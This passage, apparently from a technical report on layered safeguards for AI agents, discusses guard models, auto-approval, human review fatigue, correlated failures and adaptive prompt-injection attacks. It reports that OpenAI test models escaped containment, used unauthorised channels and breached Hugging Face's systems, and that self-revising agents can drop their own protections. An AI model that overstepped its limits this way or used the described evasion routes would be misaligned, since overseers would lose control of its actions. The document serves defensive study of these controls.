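If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second uses 100, and 5% of exchanges go on to the second, the average is 6 units per exchange, compared with 100 if the second stage checked everything.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* measures the robustness of four classifier designs by how many serious vulnerabilities hired testers found per thousand queries and how many hours they needed, on average, to find one. The production design was the most robust and needed the least compute. The paper calls this design's refusal rate acceptable, based on real traffic in the first week after release. A refusal rate counts correct refusals as well as false alarms, so when nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be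 much higher than the refusal rate.

Classifiers built for text can do badly on tool calls. A harmful call, such as one that pays $1,200 to a stranger's account, may contain no dangerous words. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested two of these classifiers on records of agents at work in *ToolSafe*. When the user had made a harmful request, Qwen3Guard caught 85% of the unsafe calls and Llama Guard 3 caught 81%. On records from AgentDojo, where planted instructions caused the unsafe calls, Qwen3Guard caught 1.7% and Llama Guard 3 caught 22%.

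### Guards that judge each tool call

Mou and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter guard model, TS-Guard, to check each tool call before it runs. It receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to a planted attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. During reinforcement learning, each wrong judgment lowered the reward by a third of its maximum.

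TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls in the AgentDojo records. GPT-4o, used as a guard, caught all of them, but its overall accuracy was 56%. The published figures imply that GPT-4o flagged about 62% of the harmless calls, compared with about 7% for TS-Guard. Mou and colleagues found that several models flagged harmless calls simply because the history contained a planted instruction. Most of a firm's traffic contains no attack, so it should set off fewer false alarms, but even a fraction of that 7% rate would be a burden at 5,000 calls a day.

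The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. Mou and colleagues compared two responses using a GPT-4o agent under attack on AgentDojo. One ended the task, and the other returned the guard's analysis to the agent so that it could try something else.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| TS-Guard, an alarm ends the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
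| TS-Guard, the agent receives the analysis | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The agent completed twice as many tasks when it got the analysis, with almost the same protection. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the agent completed about 43% of tasks with the analysis, no more than it did without a guard. On Agent Security Bench, attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded 7% of the time when it received the full analysis and 26% when it received only the safety rating. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to act on the feedback, so a firm should have its software hold the flagged call as well as explain the problem.

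A newer guard tries to balance the two kinds of error. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of agent records that are identical up to one step, where the agent does something unsafe in one record and avoids it in the other. The guard can't judge both records correctly by reacting only to the history or to a tool's name. During training, they gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately. This narrowed the accuracy gap between the two classes from 13 to 8 percentage points.

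StepGuard, a guard model with four billion parameters, reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3% on AgentDojo and a related test, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. It averaged 84.8% accuracy in judging single steps, compared with 84.0% for TS-Guard and 81.3% for GPT-5.4. A small specialised guard can therefore match a much larger general model at this task, but all three models still misjudged at least 15% of the steps.

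Guards can also catch ordinary mistakes. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that checks calls that change a record and hand-offs, in which the agent gives up or passes the customer to a person. Ordinary code checks facts such as dates and amounts. For yes-or-no questions about the conversation, a separate model estimates the probability that the answer is "yes", and the gate counts the answer as "no" only when that probability is 5% or less. In simulated telephone support, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. Results on the airline tasks from τ²-bench were mixed. The researchers omitted the hand-off check from those tasks because it had flagged 26% of the hand-offs in tasks the agent solved.

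This gate would be a poor defence against an attacker because, after one or two revisions, it lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked. This limit prevents endless loops in customer service, but a payment needs to be checked however many times the agent has revised it.

### Guards for agents that click

Guard models could be especially useful for agents that click through websites, because fixed rules are hard to apply to clicks. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,939 actions from 193 websites and had trained annotators label each one by its consequences. A safe action, such as opening a page, has no lasting effect. A low-risk action, such as adding an item to a basket, has minor and reversible effects. A high-risk action, such as sending an email, has significant or irreversible effects or involves other people.

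Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, did poorly as guards, each recognising fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions in every test. Fine-tuning a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the labelled actions raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. The fine-tuned model recognised 90% of high-risk actions on new websites of a familiar kind but 67% in entirely new fields, so a guard trained on shopping sites may miss more of them on a supplier's customs portal.

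The guards often labelled a "Checkout" button high-risk, although clicking it may only open a page where the buyer reviews the order. They also flagged early steps in a passport application, when only the final "Submit" has legal effect. In both cases they relied on what such words usually mean and lacked information about what the button does on that site. The researchers consider these results too weak for high-stakes use, since a guard that recognises even 95% of risky actions still misses one in 20. No retest of newer general models on these actions has appeared, so the scores of GPT-4o and o3 shouldn't be used as evidence against today's models.

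### Automatic approval in coding agents

Two widely used coding agents now let a model approve actions that used to need the user's approval. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox and needs approval to go outside it, for example to reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

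In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 99.3% of actions caused by certain planted instructions and 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user authorised. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer and that it offers no guarantees. It can't catch harm the agent does inside the sandbox, because it never reviews those actions.

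Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar feature, auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits to project files run without review, and a classifier checks every other action. In the version described, the classifier is Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first decides quickly whether to allow or block each action, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

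| | Harmless actions stopped | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer check removes most of the false alarms but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't authorised it to overwrite the shared history.

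A rate per action can also look much better than a rate per task. Sistla and colleagues found that auto mode wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. That can be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, because a run with 25 checked actions would then have about a 10% chance of a false alarm. Claude Code reduces the effect of false alarms by telling the agent why an action was denied and letting it try another way. It turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

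### When the guard and the agent share a model

Both companies use their own models as reviewers, so the guard and the agent often belong to the same family. Models in a family tend to have similar training data and methods. If that training taught both to treat suppliers' emails about new bank details as routine, the guard will approve the change for the same reason the agent proposed it. A planted instruction that works on one may also work on the other.

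There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. In the b3 benchmark, models judged their own output but not one another's. In a blog post on a study of 248,641 proposed code changes, Vaughan (2026) reports that AI reviewers seem to write fewer comments when the code comes from an agent in the same product. This could mean missed faults, cleaner code or fewer trivial remarks. Using a guard from another developer is a sensible but incomplete precaution, because in the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other developers' models as well.

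A firm can also make the guard's errors differ from the agent's by giving each different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. A planted email therefore never reaches the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence the classifier's decision. The classifier caught overeager actions better with this shorter record than with the full one.

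If the procurement agent proposes to pay an account ending in 9026, a guard built this way can't determine whether the number came from the firm's records or from a supplier's email. Software that tracks where data came from could supply that fact without exposing the guard to the email.

### What an approval request asks

When a firm designs a request for human approval, it decides what triggers the request, what the person sees and what a "yes" allows.

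Human approval can be triggered by an attempt to leave the sandbox, a match with a list of dangerous commands, or a rule the user wrote. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that needs approval for purchases above €5,000. By default, he leaves ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person. The approval should leave a record of who asked, who approved and when, so that an auditor can later check that the approval step worked.

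Many approval requests show the user only a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation but runs whatever code the script contains.

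A user's approval may cover a single action, every similar action for the rest of the session, or a whole plan. Broader approvals save time, but it is easy to underestimate how much they allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43% of active command-line users had created rules that let the agent run code in a language such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it run almost anything. Auto mode ignores such rules.

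### How well people review

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests; its earlier figure was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were bad. Testing whether users notice bad requests requires deliberately inserting some.

Anthropic had a research vendor test human approval with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

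The comparison probably overstates auto mode's advantage. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the testers or auto mode would have stopped harmless ones. But with a detection rate of 13.6%, human review would have to improve a lot to be a strong control. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

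Interviews support the idea of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because the requests keep coming. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A product that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that attention declines over a session and leaves this for others to test. Anthropic's experiment provides some evidence for it.

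In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't write software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

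The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the third group than in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. Because the three designs differed in several ways, we can't tell from the study why people who answered fewer requests approved more of the unwanted actions.

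### Fewer questions about larger decisions

Yan's result is a reason not to simply ask for approval less often. The better argument for fewer requests is that they can be about decisions people understand and care about. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of the plan rejections are surely about style or approach rather than safety, but they do show that people read plans.

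*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Fixed rules block the worst actions and allow the trivial ones, and a person decides the rest. The procurement agent could search a catalogue without approval, would need the manager's approval for a large order, and could never change a supplier's bank details. *From Delegation to Action Approval* adds that with checkpoints and an undo function, people wouldn't have to catch every mistake beforehand. That works for a draft order but not for an email the agent has already sent.

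The wording of an approval request can also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested an approval screen that restates what the user wanted and describes what the action would lead to. People understood the situation better, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions with this screen than with a log containing the same evidence, although the difference in approvals is uncertain because the sample was small.

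For the mistaken bearings order, such a screen would show the manager the message "You asked for 400 bearings. This order is for 4,000 and costs $12,000." The approval should apply only to that exact order, so the agent has to ask again if the quantity or the supplier changes. As with the spending rule, the figures should come from the purchasing database, not the agent.

People switch off a guard that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in its automatic code reviewer to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that users bypass a slow or noisy check. The same choice would be riskier for payments, where one miss can cost more than a year's worth of interruptions. The firm can measure the trade-off by occasionally slipping a harmless fake order into the approval queue and counting how often the manager rejects it.

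## How the layers combine, and when they fail together

The procurement firm can combine all these controls by picking a model trained to resist planted instructions, putting a policy engine between the model and its tools, and having a guard model review the calls that the policy engine allows. How much this improves on the best single control depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

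### The chance that every layer fails

With three layers, an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. The chance of that is

$$P(F_1, F_2, F_3) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2)$$

Here $F_1$ means that the first layer fails. The term $P(F_2 \mid F_1)$ is how often the second layer fails on attacks that got past the first, and the last term is how often the third fails on attacks that got past both.

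Suppose the model obeys 2% of planted instructions, the rules alone miss 5% of attacks, and the guard alone misses 20%. If the failures are independent, getting past one layer doesn't change the chance of getting past the next, so 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.02%, of attacks succeed. But suppose the attacks that fool the model are mostly ones that resemble ordinary business, such as a polite note about new bank details. If the rules miss 50% of these and the guard misses 80% of those the rules miss, then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8%, of all attacks succeed, forty times as many.

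Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the difference. Attacks that fool the model are a small part of the total, so the overall miss rates could still be 5% for the rules and 20% for the guard. To detect the difference, the firm has to run the same attacks against every layer and record which ones each layer misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, relate the chance that two layers both fail on an input to the correlation between their failures. In the notation used above, their result is

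$$P(F_1, F_2) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2) + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{P(F_i)\,[1 - P(F_i)]}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of layer $i$'s results, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. In the invented case, the model and the rules would both fail on 0.1% of attacks if their failures were independent. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 1%, because the second term is much larger than the product of the failure rates when both rates are small.

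Because shared failures matter so much, Dung and Mai (2025) conclude in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often.

Two layers give combined protection only against hazards that both address. Training a model to resist planted instructions does not stop a dishonest clerk, so the firm has one layer fewer against the clerk than it thinks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts published defences by the part of the system they protect and the time scale of the attack. It finds no defence for seven of the 28 combinations, and most defences cover well-studied attacks. Even layers that make up for each other's weaknesses can fail against a combined attack, as filtering and circuit breaking did in O'Brien and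 colleagues' experiment.

### Rules and guard models miss different actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often gates on an agent's actions fail together. The test set contains 1,119 actions, 560 of which a gate should block. The five gates were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges (three Claude models and one GPT model). The table shows two of the gate pairs.

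| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The patterns missed more actions than either judge did, but adding them to a judge cut its misses from 10.5% to 1.3%. Adding a second judge instead cut them only to 5.2%.

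Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that all the gates miss, and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The patterns and the judge in the table are equivalent to about 2.1 layers, and the two judges to 1.3. When Yang counted a judge's referral to a person as a miss, all four judges together were equivalent to about 1.7 layers.

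Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang added a DeepSeek judge, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with one another's. This weakens the case for adding a second guard from another developer. It is less relevant to whether the guard and the agent should come from different developers, because Yang compared judges with other judges, not with the agents they would supervise.

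Improving a gate doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Adding a set of patterns for cloud services lowered the patterns' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new set caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The judges had already caught almost all the additional actions it caught.

Yang's results also depend on whether a request for human review counts as a catch. One judge requested review in 47 of the 560 cases. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The right count depends on how the reviewer responds. Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused a dangerous command, so a firm shouldn't count every request for review as a catch.

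The figures probably overstate how well the text patterns work, because their developers tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after failures on another. On the remaining collection, which covers cloud systems that the patterns don't target, they missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. Even if two gates fail independently, a gate with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions that the other misses.

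Yang also ran the patterns and three judges on another research team's set of risky commands. Every gate missed most of them, and the misses of the patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Some actions are hard for any method to recognise, which is enough to make very different gates fail together. The evidence therefore supports combining rules with a guard model, but not relying on the product of their miss rates to estimate how often both will fail.

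### Testing the assembled system

Layers can also change what other layers receive. A filter that removes part of a supplier's email, for example, leaves the guard less of the message to check. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish how often two safeguards fail on the same input from how often an attack succeeds against the whole system.

Researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected chat model, and attacked it with prompts that a program had optimised against each safeguard. A guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard, which changes some characters in the prompt and compares the model's answers, cut it to 65%. The other five made no clear difference, so the stack relied almost entirely on the guard model. The researchers then tried a different kind of attack with a thirtieth of the search budget, and the guard was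 much weaker against it, letting 19% through.

In every comparison with enough data to judge, the complete stack also let through more attacks than the separate measurements predicted. It refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with an estimate of 60%. An attack has to get past every layer, but any single layer can stop a harmless action, so false alarms build up as layers are added. These tests used single prompts and no tools, so the percentages don't apply to agents. Still, a firm that adds a layer to its agent should measure how many good orders the whole system stops.

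Sometimes one layer breaks another. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes wrapping four defences for an agent's memory around one another, which left one of them unable to reach the stored data. That defence failed on every question until the fault was fixed. Luckily, the fault caused a crash, because a defence that fails silently can produce results that look valid.

### Does the choice of model still matter?

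If the runtime controls are good enough, the firm might choose its model purely for usefulness. Two recent systems seem to support this.

SecureGARD converts each tool call into a general action, such as sending an email, and looks up which facts the software must have verified before the action can proceed. It forbids any call that goes beyond what the user asked for. If a call is within the user's request but a required fact is missing, SecureGARD holds the call while the agent tries to establish that fact. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora. A planted email contains a false address for her and a claim that someone has already verified it. SecureGARD ignores the claim and holds the call. When the agent looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address, SecureGARD forbids the original call.

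Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the system in *SecureGARD* on AgentDojo with five backbone models. No attack succeeded with any of the models, while the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from 23.4% to 61.4%. They take this as a sign that the security comes mainly from the runtime rules.

CAITLYN screens text before it reaches the agent, first with pattern rules and then with a language model that checks whatever the rules let through. In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the system with nine models on 240 attacks. Across the models, 0% to 3.3% of attacks succeeded, and the agents safely completed 25.8% to 60.4% of tasks. They advise deployers to choose a model by its usefulness and cost.

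The CAITLYN comparison can't support that advice on its own. Liang and colleagues changed the model for both the agent and the screening at the same time, and the comparison doesn't include results for each model without CAITLYN. Some of the nine models may have resisted the attacks without its help.

Another problem is that SecureGARD's attack success rates of zero don't show what the model contributes, because a runtime control that stops every attack in a test produces a zero with any model. Xiong and colleagues' results for weaker controls are more informative. The table shows their AgentDojo results for two models. "Tool filter" means limiting which tools the agent can use, and DRIFT combines rules that change with isolation of planted text.

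| Runtime control | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3.8-Flash | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 2.8% | 67.4% | 87.3% |
| Tool filter | 9.0% | 0.8% | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 2.5% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| DRIFT | 2.3% | 0.4% | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 29.1% |
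| SecureGARD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 61.4% |

With every control that let some attacks through, fewer attacks succeeded against Qwen3.8-Flash than against GPT-4o-mini. Qwen with no added control was about as secure as GPT-4o-mini with DRIFT, and it completed far more of the ordinary tasks. A firm choosing between these two models only for usefulness would have got the more secure one by luck.

The table also shows why the firm can't multiply rates from separate tests. Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate to 38% of its unprotected level. The same proportional reduction would have cut Qwen's rate from 2.8% to about 1.1%, but it fell only to 2.5%. On Agent Security Bench, the same calculation overestimates Qwen's rate, predicting 3.4% when the measured rate was 0.5%. A control's effect depends on which attacks get past the model, and sometimes on how well the model writes the control's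 rules.

Shi and colleagues' earlier results allow the same calculation for Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions. Progent's runtime rules failed to stop about 2.5% of the attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o alone, and about 6% of those that had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign alone. With Progent added, Meta-SecAlign still had the lower attack success rate, 0.3% compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. But if Progent had stopped as large a share of the attacks that got past Meta-SecAlign's training, that model's rate would have been closer to 0.1%.

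#### What happened inside SecureGARD

Xiong and colleagues also traced 477 attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent through the system, which shows where the protection came from. SecureGARD processed tool results to isolate suspect text before the agent read them, and it altered at least one result in 421 runs. The agent proposed an action in line with the attacker's aim in only 38 runs. The check on actions rejected or delayed such an action in 13 runs, and one went ahead in 26, none of which completed the attack.

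Most of the protection therefore came before the agent chose an action. When the agent proposed something the attacker wanted, the final check often let it through, and the attack failed for another reason, such as the agent never taking a step the attack needed. If an attacker got past the earlier processing, the final check looks much weaker than the overall rate of 0% suggests.

None of the 477 attacks succeeded, so the formula for tests without a failure gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the success rate of attacks of the same kind. Xiong and colleagues ran the same 477 attacks with four random seeds, but the resulting 1,908 runs provide less evidence than 1,908 different attacks would. The AgentDojo tests also covered the complete set of tasks, including some from which SecureGARD had learned its rules. But no attack succeeded on two other benchmarks that were not used to write the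 rules.

The model matters most where no runtime control applies, such as when it writes an inaccurate summary of a contract or gives a plausible but wrong delivery date. Ruddell found that some models make such errors without a detectable internal signal, so a guard that checks for one won't catch them. In these cases the firm depends on the model's accuracy and on the dispositions it acquired in training, some of which persist from pretraining.

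### Attackers who adapt

Static tests are inconclusive because adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken defences that scored almost perfectly against fixed ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks raised success rates against defences inside the model from near zero to over 90%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

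Agents that read web pages visually fare even worse. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive attacks compromised two kinds of web agent about 92% of the time, averaged over the defences. With one defence, SnapGuard, fixed attacks compromised one of the agents 15.9% of the time, but adaptive attacks compromised it 80.6% of the time.

Controls outside the model may resist attacks better than defences inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* found that attacks on agents protected by Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time with a standard attack and 2.6% with one aimed at Progent's policy model. The paper calls the contrast with defences inside the model suggestive, not conclusive. That is fair, because a single hand-written attack doesn't show what a more persistent attacker could do.

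A new kind of attack can defeat many layers at once, even if the attacker didn't target them. Liang and colleagues wrote attacks that hide in ordinary content, such as an altered contact record for a vendor. The attacks succeeded between 72.5% and 80.0% of the time on three agents, and none of the fixed defences tested made much difference. The defences all screened for text that resembles an instruction, so they all missed false records.

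CAITLYN has a slower component that writes new detection rules from attacks the system missed. Four such rules brought the attack success rate down to about 39%. A simulated attacker then read the rules and, with up to five attempts to rewrite each blocked text, got 38 of 113 texts past the screening. After another update, the screening caught all 38, but false alarms rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. Updating therefore helps, but only after someone has noticed that an attack succeeded.

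An attacker who adapts also makes the arithmetic less reliable. Yang's joint miss rates are averages over a fixed list of actions, but an attacker can search for one email that gets past every layer. That same email has to defeat all the layers, though, and Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that such inputs can be much rarer than separate tests suggest. Testers can't calculate either effect from the layers' individual scores, so they have to attack the complete system.

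### What switching off a layer can show

Researchers usually estimate a layer's contribution by switching it off and repeating the test, a method called ablation. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that 16 of 19 layered defences had been evaluated by removing or isolating components. It then switched off one stage of a layered defence in several ways, and between 12 and 674 decisions changed, depending on the method. If the procurement firm turns off its guard model, for example, the software has to either allow or block the calls the guard would have reviewed, and that choice determines whether the guard seems valuable or useless.

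In CAITLYN's own ablation, the pattern rules alone caught 5.4% of one set of attacks and the language-model screening alone caught 73.1%. Together they should have caught at most 78.5%, but the full system caught 89.2%. The screening must have worked differently in the full system than it did alone, so the difference between 73.1% and 89.2% doesn't measure what the pattern rules contribute.

The number of blocked calls is a poor measure of how well an agent is protected. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks through the add-on instructions that agents load, runtime guardrails for Claude Code blocked several risky tool calls but didn't reduce the overall attack success rate. Written safety instructions for another agent, Codex, did reduce it, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The comparison used only 60 cases and different agents, so it doesn't show that instructions are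 better than guardrails. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a trained guard worked better than putting the policy in the agent's prompt. It cut the attack success rate by 40% to 44% relative to the prompt and rejected fewer harmless requests.

A layer may also appear useless because an earlier one stopped everything it would have caught. In *MutMem* (2026), a label on stored memories kept the agent from selecting any poisoned ones, so a later safeguard that withholds suspect memories had nothing to withhold. The test therefore does not measure that safeguard's value. The safeguard might be redundant, or it might be the only protection that works when a label is wrong.

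This ambiguity is dangerous when someone is trying to make an agent faster or cheaper. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly revise themselves and keep a revision if it passes a test. When two safeguards prevent the same harm, removing one doesn't change the results. Under a simple test, the agent ended up unprotected in five of six series of revisions. Under a stricter test, which accepted a revision only if the agent stayed protected with any single layer removed, this happened in none of the six. The stricter test didn't reduce the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks in that setting, but in another simulation the rate fell by 35 percentage points.

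The procurement firm can apply the same test by hand. Suppose its spending limit hasn't blocked an order for a year because the model never proposed one that was too large. Someone might delete the limit as unnecessary, and the platform might later switch to a less careful model. Before deleting the limit, the firm should run its tests with the limit switched off, then with the manager approving everything, and check that the remaining layers still stop a bad order.

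Few experiments are designed to separate all the layers. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated control rooms, lets testers switch ten policy layers on and off independently of the model. None of the experiments described here changed a model's pretraining data while keeping its runtime controls the same, so the combined effect of data filtering and runtime rules on an agent is still unknown.

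### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from outside the benchmarks. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, mainly an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the models were running with reduced safeguards. They acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

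Several layers failed, including the models' own conduct. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and that OpenAI found no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report said that the agent was mapping out what it could do and wasn't trying to break things. The models were pursuing their assigned task in a way that nobody had authorised.

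The test environment also failed to contain them. Monitoring protects a system only if someone acts on what it finds, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report lists unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage the agents caused in early July.

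These failures were not independent. A test of hacking ability needs a model that is good at hacking, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that might have restrained it. The test environment therefore had to contain the models most able to escape while another layer was weaker than usual. Its record of containing ordinary models would have been a poor guide to how well it would contain these. In the formula, a single decision raised both the failure rate of the first layer and the conditional failure rate of the next.

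Hugging Face's security staff and systems did work. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. This layer belonged to another organisation and didn't depend on OpenAI's decisions about the test, but it took effect only after the agents had broken in.

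We can't estimate a failure rate from one incident, and a hacking test is very different from ordering bearings. But an ordinary firm can also weaken several layers with one decision. During a shortage, the procurement firm might raise the spending limit, approve unfamiliar suppliers and ask the manager to clear orders within minutes. Its controls would then be weakest in the same week that its agent was reading the most email from strangers.

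## Deciding which stage and which party should carry a control

The procurement firm has more possible controls than it can use. Its finance director wants someone to approve large orders, its lawyers want the agent to treat suppliers fairly, and its security team wants quotes to stay confidential. For each requirement, the firm has to work out whether training data, the choice of model or the software around the agent can meet it, and which organisation should be responsible.

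### Turning a requirement into a control

Koch proposes a five-step method for this and demonstrates it on an imaginary procurement agent. The first step is to write down the aim. The second is to restate it as a tuple, a fixed list of parts:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

Here $a$ is the actor, $x$ is the type of action, and $r$ is the resource or outside effect involved. The condition $\phi$ determines when the control applies, and $\delta$ is the decision to allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a person, rewrite it or only log it. Finally, $\epsilon$ is the evidence the control produces, and $o$ is the person or team responsible for the control.

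The table fills in the tuple for two of the requirements in Koch's example. The evidence is his, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Part | Approval above €5,000 | Fair ranking of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The procurement agent | The procurement agent |
| Action | Create a purchase order | Rank the suppliers that sent quotes |
| Resource | The firm's money | Each supplier's chance of an order |
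| Condition | The total is above €5,000 and nobody has approved this order | The ranking is unfair |
| Decision | Escalate to a person | Unclear |
| Evidence | Approval token, requester's identity, time, unalterable log | Audit reports, an explanation template, a register of exceptions |
| Owner | Head of purchasing | Head of purchasing |

The second column runs into trouble at the condition, because no program can look up whether a ranking is unfair.

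The third step is to judge whether software could enforce the requirement while the agent works. Koch's criteria are whether the harm must be prevented before the agent acts, whether software can observe the relevant facts in time, whether the rule is definite, how much human judgement it needs, whether mistakes are hard to undo, and whether the logs clearly show what the control did.

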